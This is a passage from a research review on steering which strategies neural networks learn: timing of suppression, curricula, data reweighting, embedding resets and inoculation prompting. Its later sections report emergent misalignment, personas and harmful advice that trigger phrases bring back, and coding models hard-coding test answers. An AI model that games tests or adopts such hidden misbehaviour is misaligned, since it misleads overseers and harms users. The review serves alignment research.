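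Larger models can behave similarly. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a method that removes from parameter updates the directions that build a shortcut. Applying the method only once, at the start of training, let the shortcut form as usual, but applying it at every step prevented it from forming.

A temporary block could still slow the shortcut's return if the model learns the harder skill in the meantime, because gradient starvation would then hold back the shortcut. In the earlier two-label example, if the harder feature alone gave 99% confidence, the shortcut would get a fiftieth of its initial training signal, though long training could make up for that.

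It also matters when the intervention starts. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) studied a model that learned during reinforcement learning to answer questions about videos without relying enough on the video. The researchers applied the same penalty for the same number of steps, starting before the shortcut appeared, as it appeared, or after it was well established. On their measure of the shortcut, where lower is better, the early start brought the score down to 0.60, the middle start brought it down to only about 0.74 to 0.78, and the late start left it between 0.78 and 0.88.

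### Teaching the simple rule first

By contrast, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, found a benefit from starting with the easy solution. They asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. One of these features was enough to classify six bugs correctly, and the other two were exceptions.

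Each person had five blocks of 48 trials with feedback, then a test without it. In one group, exceptions rose from none of the trials in the first block to half in the last. A second group had the reverse order, and a third had one exception in every four trials throughout. All three groups saw each bug equally often overall. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of trials.

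The table shows what percentage of learners still used only the simple rule at test and what percentage had also learned the exceptions. The rest answered in other ways.

| Order of training | Rule only, people | Rule only, networks | Rule and exceptions, people | Rule and exceptions, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule first | 22.2 | 19.4 | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| No curriculum | 30.2 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 41.3 |
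| Exceptions first | 56.9 | 58.3 | 19.4 | 29.2 |

The difference between 22.2% (16 of 72 people) and 30.2% (19 of 63) is weak evidence by itself, because it could easily be chance. The difference in the share of people who learned the exceptions, 65.3% against 44.4%, is more convincing.

The groups also differed in what they saw last. People who began with exceptions saw none in their last block, so they may have forgotten them. To check this in the networks, the researchers added a final block with the same mix of bugs for all three groups. The harm from starting with exceptions disappeared, while starting with the rule still improved accuracy on exceptions, by 4.0 percentage points instead of 6.3. The people had no such final block, so the 56.9% may largely reflect what they had seen last.

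Rubruck and colleagues argue that the curriculum helps learners get past a simple rule they have already adopted. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, some first practised a different task that needed one feature, and others practised one that needed two. The curriculum raised the share who learned the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature practice, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. It therefore helped more in the group likely to have the stronger habit of using a single feature.

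In the bug task, the easy solution lost its advantage because the data changed. By the last block, the simple rule was right only half the time, so learners who relied on it kept getting feedback that it was wrong. This is like the balanced data described earlier, except that the balance comes late. In the BERT experiment, the text never changed, and syntactic attention kept lowering the loss whenever the penalty allowed it.

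In the bug task, the simple rule is most of the correct answer, so a learner can keep it and add two exceptions. Syntactic attention is similarly useful, but early in training it also competed with a strategy that was worth learning sooner.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because neither tested the other's method. The closest equivalent to teaching the rule first would be to promote syntactic attention in BERT for a few thousand steps and then stop, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues only tested promoting it throughout training. It is also unclear from 240 trials whether learners without a curriculum would have caught up later, as the ordinary BERT model did.

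A developer who can supply plenty of counterexamples later may want to teach the easy rule first, especially if the harder skill builds on it. Early suppression makes more sense when the easy mechanism will keep working on the training data and a useful competing mechanism needs time to form.

### Choosing the window

Finding the right window for a new model requires measurement, starting with a pilot of at least two runs from the same starting parameters, one ordinary and one with the mechanism suppressed throughout. The suppressed run is essential because some transitions may be visible only under suppression, as the one at step 6,000 was in BERT. Repeating both runs with another random seed shows how much the timing of the transitions varies by chance.

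The pilot should save checkpoints often and test the skills directly. Dahiya and Blondin found a dip in Pythia's accuracy on repeated names that the general loss did not reveal. Because the public checkpoints around the dip are 1,000 steps apart, they also used a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps, which let them place the dip's lowest point at step 2,850.

The next job is to locate the transitions. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues look for the step t at which a score f accelerates most:

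break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. Suppose a score is 21% at step 15,000, 23% at 20,000, 45% at 25,000 and 50% at 30,000. With Δ = 5,000, the value is 22 − 2 = 20 points at step 20,000 and 5 − 22 = −17 points at step 25,000, so the break is at step 20,000. For a loss, the sign needs reversing, because the formula would otherwise find where a drop levels off instead of where it begins.

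Average loss can hide transitions that happen at different times for different examples. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for these transitions by grouping examples whose losses change together. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the examples by digit position but did not reveal when the model learned to carry. Splitting each change in loss among different directions of movement in the parameters did reveal it. This method is useful when a developer does not know in advance which skills to test.

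Once the developer has located the transitions, they can vary the timing. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) provide a good template in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, which studies weight decay and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). They tried stopping each method at different times, starting it at different times, and applying it only during a 50-epoch window at different points in training. Delaying weight decay by 50 epochs raised the test error from 5% to 7%, while applying it for only the first 50 was almost as good as using it throughout. Data augmentation worked about equally well in any window, so a critical period for one method doesn't imply one for another.

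If the alternative transition comes at step 6,000, as in BERT, reasonable release times might be steps 1,500, 3,000, 4,500, 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000. Each run can branch from a checkpoint of the permanently suppressed run, provided the checkpoint includes the optimiser's stored values. The runs should be compared both at equal total steps and at equal steps after release. Repeating a late release with a higher learning rate would show whether the network had lost the ability to learn the mechanism or its updates were just too small.

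The developer also needs to decide beforehand what counts as success. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and added safety-related data from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The later starts often gave the safest models under ordinary text generation, but starting at once was best with a method that steers away from text the model itself flags as harmful. An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the comparison does not isolate timing. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) suppressed syntactic attention and induction heads in two-layer models and judged the result by how well the models' predictions matched human reading behaviour. The best time to stop suppression for that goal may differ from the best time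 for grammar or loss.

After choosing a release time, the developer should test it on new random seeds, because luck inflates the best result in a sweep. The developer should also check it again on a larger model, since the timing can change with size. The dip that Dahiya and Blondin studied was deepest at step 2,000 in the public Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but at step 1,000 in the model with 1 billion. Tying the release to a measured transition is therefore safer than copying a step number from a smaller model.

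Finally, the chosen run and the ordinary run should continue well past the point where their curves flatten, with regular tests for the return of the suppressed mechanism. In BERT, tripling the length of training erased the measurable gain. Those results stop at 300,000 of a planned million steps because longer runs often became numerically unstable, so the final levels are still unknown.

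## Shaping which strategies a model adopts

A developer may care more about which strategy the finished model uses than about when a skill appears. Several strategies can fit the training data perfectly and still give different answers on new inputs, as with the network that told stars from moons by their location. Researchers have tried to influence which strategy a model learns by reweighting the training data, repeatedly erasing part of a network, and adding instructions that account for unwanted behaviour. These methods can change the outcome greatly, but the unwanted strategy often remains in a form that ordinary tests don't detect.

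### Working backwards from a desired mechanism

In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet start with the internal change they want and calculate which training examples to give more or less weight. The calculation relies on susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Structural Inference* (2025). A susceptibility measures how much some property of a network would change if training put slightly more weight on one example.

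For an attention head, the researchers in effect hold the rest of the network fixed and make many small random changes to the head's parameters, favouring changes that keep the loss low. They then calculate

susceptibility = −covariance(overall loss, loss on one token − overall loss).

This resembles the influence measure of Lee and colleagues, but it relates a head to a token rather than one token to another. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means damaging the head tends to make the token harder to predict, so the head probably helps predict it. A positive value means the head hinders its prediction.

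The susceptibilities form a table, χ, with a row for each head and a column for each token. If dh lists small changes in the tokens' weights and dμ lists the resulting changes in the heads, then, apart from a constant factor,

dμ = χ dh.

Patterning runs this in reverse:

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. It gives the smallest reweighting that should produce the desired change, with size measured by the sum of squares. Suppose three groups of text affect one property with susceptibilities of 3, 0 and −1. To raise the property by 1, the formula changes their weights by 0.3, 0 and −0.1, because 3 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 1. Using only the first group would take a change of 0.33, which is slightly larger overall.

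The formula is accurate only for very small changes. Useful interventions are much larger, so researchers have to retrain the model to check the prediction.

### Speeding up or preventing induction heads

Wang and Murfet tested the method on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. One pattern in its table of susceptibilities linked repeated pairs of tokens to the induction heads and the earlier heads they depend on. The researchers scored each training token on this pattern and multiplied the loss on the strongest examples by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models with each multiplier.

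With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. All the reweighted models predicted ordinary text worse than the unmodified model did, and the model with a weight of 0 was the worst.

This is good evidence that the measurement identifies text that matters for induction, but looking for repeated pairs, as HAPAX does, finds such text with much less computation. Wang and Murfet's measurements took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the computation needed to train the model. Such measurements would be more useful for a mechanism whose training examples nobody knows how to pick out. The experiment measured the effect on copying and general prediction, not on abstractive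 tasks, so it does not show whether any harder skill benefited.

### Two rules with perfect training accuracy

Wang and Murfet's other experiment concerns a choice between two complete solutions. A transformer is trained to classify whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets nests correctly, as in (()()). It could check the nesting or just count whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. The training data contains no sequences like ))((, where the counts match but the nesting is wrong, so both rules score 100% on it. Testing a model on these missing sequences shows which rule it has learned, because a nesting rule scores close to 1 and a counting rule close to 0.

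To predict which rule training will favour, the researchers use the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the parameters must be set for a solution to work. Around a solution is a region of parameter settings whose loss is within a small margin of the solution's own. Halving the margin divides the volume of that region by about 2^λ, so an eighth remains if λ is 3 and a thirty-second if λ is 5. A solution with a lower λ tolerates more changes to its parameters and counts as simpler.

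Bayesian theory turns this into a preference between solutions A and B:

log odds of A = n × (loss of B − loss of A) + (λ of B − λ of A) × log n,

where n is the number of examples and the formula leaves out smaller terms. If the losses are equal and A's coefficient is lower by 0.5, then 10,000 examples favour A by about 100 to 1. The coefficient has much the same role as description length in Marty and colleagues' account. Applying the formula here assumes that gradient descent chooses between solutions roughly as Bayesian inference would, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is a hypothesis.

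They measured how individual training examples affected λ for models that had learned each rule. Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and for much of their length more brackets have closed than opened. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them to the training data doesn't directly indicate which rule to use.

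The researchers replaced many of the incorrect sequences in the training data with extra examples of one kind, then trained 100 models on each version.

| Training data | Effect on λ | Average accuracy on the missing sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Falls for both, but more for nesting | 0.497 |

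The "almost nested" data worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" data moved models towards nesting, but it did so by making nesting simpler, whereas the researchers had expected it to make counting more complex. They suggest that the change to the data was too large for the formula.

Another possible, less technical explanation for both results is that the extra data rewarded one way of checking the brackets more than the other. For much of an "almost equal" sequence, there have been more closing brackets than opening ones so far, so checking for that error, as a nesting rule must, helps to reject the sequence. In an "almost nested" sequence, the error appears only at the end, where comparing the totals detects it just as well.

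It was much easier to steer models towards the shortcut than away from it. Wang and Murfet also needed models that had already learned each rule, and they used the missing sequences to identify them. A developer who has such sequences could usually add them to the training data. In the formula above, an average loss difference of 0.01 over 10,000 examples adds 100 to the log odds, while the difference of 0.5 in λ adds only 4.6. Patterning is therefore most attractive when a developer can test for the wrong strategy but cannot produce enough counterexamples to train on.

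### A reward model that prefers long answers

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. People often preferred the longer answer, so the model can learn to reward length and formatting.

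The researchers measured this with RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in different styles. In Easy pairs, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In Hard pairs, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in Normal pairs both answers have the same style. The researchers reweighted 74,508 training pairs to raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, then retrained the model. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five runs, before and after retraining.

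| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

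The preference for style almost disappeared in chat, fell in mathematics and stayed the same in code. But on the Normal pairs, where style cannot help, the model showed no sign of getting better at the harder skill of judging content, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

The large drop on safe requests that merely sound dangerous occurred largely because the method had cut the average weight of 2,112 training pairs to 0.27. In these pairs, people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Restoring their weight to 1 reduced the fall on Easy pairs from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on Hard pairs. A target with separate goals for each type of prompt also avoided most of the drop, but it gained less on Hard pairs and lowered accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

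RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the headline gain of 14.2 points partly measures how well the method hit its own target. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. But the same weights also raised Hard accuracy in other models without new measurements, by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, though by only 2.8 in a model from another family. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the calculation, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

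### Erasing what the model has memorised

Language models can also rely on either context or memorised facts. In "The gluck is wug", a reader can tell from position alone that "gluck" is a noun. A model that has memorised which words are nouns doesn't need to use position, and it may fail on new words.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing words with random embeddings, which carry no memorised information. Early in training, BERT models could often identify the part of speech of such words from context, but their accuracy fell to chance as training continued. Pythia's accuracy on a simple logic task rose and fell in a similar way.

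To preserve the ability, the researchers used active forgetting, a method others had developed to help models learn new languages. In these experiments, it reset all the token embeddings to random values, typically every 1,000 steps, and left the rest of the network alone. Anything stored in the embeddings is soon lost, so the other layers have to infer a word's role from its context. On an artificial version of the noun task, small transformers trained this way became almost perfect on words they had never seen.

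The resets also prevent the model from storing lasting facts in its embeddings, so Anand and colleagues stopped them partway through training. When they chose the stopping point well, the model memorised common words and still used context for rare and new ones. When they stopped too soon, the model kept this ability to use context only some of the time. In a separate task, a small GPT-style model with resets during the first 8,000 steps relied on memory for common tokens about 90% as much as usual. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not preserve the ability to handle new words.

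They also fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps, giving about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step and restoring the originals afterwards. They tested the model on arguments of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where the answer is Z. When X was an unseen token, the model's score rose from 0.02 to 0.927. With ordinary letters, it barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.923.

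The score compares only Y and Z, so guessing would give 0.5. A score of 0.02 means the model almost always preferred Y, the word that followed "X are" earlier in the prompt. Copying would give the same answer. The researchers did not examine the heads responsible, but the fine-tuning may have weakened copying as well as teaching the model to handle new tokens.

These experiments are about keeping a strategy, not learning it sooner. The ability to use context also appeared early in ordinary training, and active forgetting stopped memorised information from displacing it. It is still unknown whether the resets would help in the full training of a large language model.

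### Explaining bad behaviour in the prompt

The unwanted strategies in current language models are often more serious than copying. For example, fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers try to prevent this with inoculation prompting, in which they ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove the request afterwards.

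In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Normally, the model learned both habits and used them in other subjects too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts omitted that instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction also weakened the capitals habit somewhat in GPT-4.1, but not in a smaller Qwen model.

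The explanation is similar to gradient starvation. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish with probability p, where p is 2% normally and 98% when the model is told to use Spanish. The error on a Spanish training answer, 1 − p, is then 0.98 without the instruction and 0.02 with it. Because the instruction already accounts for the language, little error is left to change how the model behaves in general. The capitals are still unlikely, so the model still learns them. The instruction acts as a shortcut that the developer supplies during training and removes afterward.

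Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it. In the security-flaw experiment, telling the model that it was malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention any bad behaviour had little effect. The malicious prompt limited how far the bad behaviour spread, but the model still wrote insecure code.

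Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method while fine-tuning a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored lower. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience score higher made it rely less on this shortcut once the instruction was removed, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Naming the wrong topic, such as food, worked much worse.

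How well inoculation works depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In a mathematics task where the model learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across four tests. But inoculation also helped one model that showed no reward hacking under any of the prompts before training, so the explanation based on surprise doesn't cover every case.

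Inoculation prompting is also difficult because many models refuse to misbehave on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes small trained components as an alternative to prompts, found that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour in the original model. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of their six inoculated models also became more willing to misbehave when asked.

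### Behaviour that returns with the right cue

A model that learns to behave badly only when told to may also do so when a prompt resembles that instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this in models inoculated against adopting a Hitler persona. The original instruction brought the persona back, as did "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Some unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the instruction also brought it back.

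These triggers are hard to predict from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity between the texts did, so measuring it could help developers search for triggers before releasing a model.

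In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to build a cleaner boundary. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. According to these documents, AI systems may behave unsafely in a "quarantine" mode marked by the token but behave normally elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt saying it was in this mode.

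A model with 120 billion parameters gave harmful advice outside the mode 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts without the special documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The first model still learned harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German or in a Shakespearean style. However, ordinary inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice further, did about as well on the broader tests, and preserved the harmless features at least as well.

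The same recipe did not work reliably at 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results at 550 billion. More documents helped only up to a point. In a separate series of runs, harmful advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion.

The new token did not confine the harmful behaviour either. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode" raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to 51%, and "in simulation mode" raised it to 43%. Neither phrase had produced any harmful advice before the harmful fine-tuning.

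### Changing the network during fine-tuning

Wichers and colleagues also mention two methods that limit what fine-tuning teaches by acting inside the network rather than through prompts. Concept ablation, developed by Casademunt and others, removes directions in the model's internal vectors that represent an unwanted concept during fine-tuning, so strengthening them has no benefit in training. Gradient routing, developed by Cloud and others, controls which parameters each piece of data can change. A developer could send the updates from suspect examples to one part of the network and later delete that part.

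Unlike inoculation prompting, concept ablation requires identifying the right directions to remove, and gradient routing requires a way to decide which data to route. A model might also represent the ablated concept in other directions, much as Şahin and colleagues' penalised model learned another way to copy. In gradient routing, if the chosen part of the network still contributes to predictions during training, it can also reduce the error that the rest of the network would learn from, as the weak model does in ensemble debiasing.

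### Reward hacking as a shortcut

Reward hacking looks like a shortcut that absorbs the training signal. A coding model can pass the tests by solving the problem or, sometimes, by hard-coding the expected answers. In reinforcement learning, comparing attempts can make this problem worse than ordinary gradient starvation.

Many methods reinforce an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for the same problem. Suppose a model hacks the tests in 90% of its attempts and always passes when it does. In the other 10% it tries to solve the problem and succeeds 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.93, so honest attempts score 0.63 below it on average, and training discourages them. If hacks earn nothing, the average reward falls to 0.03 and honest attempts score 0.27 above it on average.

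Blocking hacks could therefore plausibly speed up learning, but only if some honest attempts succeed. If they all fail, every attempt gets zero reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The path-star experiments had the same problem when researchers removed the lookup without providing easier steps.

Wichers and colleagues ran the closest experiment here, though it did not measure how fast the model learned. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 on solutions that all cheated by returning a fixed value for the visible test. With inoculation, the model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before fine-tuning. The data contained no correct solutions, so the model can't have learned to solve the problems from it. The researchers think the model learned to follow instructions and write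 valid code, which let it use skills it already had.

O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model both for giving harmful advice and for following precise formatting instructions. The model kept its improved instruction-following outside the quarantine mode. But giving harmful advice was not an easier way to earn the formatting reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can earn the same reward through either a hack or the intended skill.

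Researchers could test this directly by forking a training run, leaving the hack available in only one branch, and regularly measuring both models on hidden tests. The measurements should include prompts that discourage hacking, because the model trained with the hack available may be able to solve a problem and still cheat.

### Whether the model finds another shortcut

One reason for optimism is that a modest change can decide between two strategies that fit the data equally well. Wang and Murfet's extra bracket sequences removed one rule from all 100 models, even though the rules agreed on every added sequence. Anand and colleagues kept the strategy that resetting the embeddings had protected, even after they stopped the resets. Another reason is that inoculation seems to work outside small experiments. *Conditional misalignment* cites a report that it reduced emergent misalignment by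 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production training, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

The opposing argument is that blocking one easy strategy favours the next easiest, which may not be the intended one. If five shortcuts are all simpler than the intended skill and fit the data equally well, a model blocked from using one could still learn any of the other four. The bracket task had only two known solutions, and researchers could test for each, but a developer training a large model has no such list of solutions to test for.

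O'Brien and colleagues saw something like this in their reinforcement learning runs. When they added formatting instructions to the test questions, harmful answers became more common even without the quarantine token. The formatting had been present throughout training, and the model had partly learned to treat it as a cue for harmful advice. The formatting had much less effect with inoculation prompting, perhaps because that prompt explicitly requests bad advice, so the model learned to rely less on the formatting as a cue.

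Both arguments depend on what still earns reward after the intervention. If a model can get the same reward from a slightly different cue, it will tend to learn to use that cue with further training. The bracket experiment suggests that changing the data can make the intended strategy more competitive without removing every alternative, though many of the models still answered as a model that counts brackets would.
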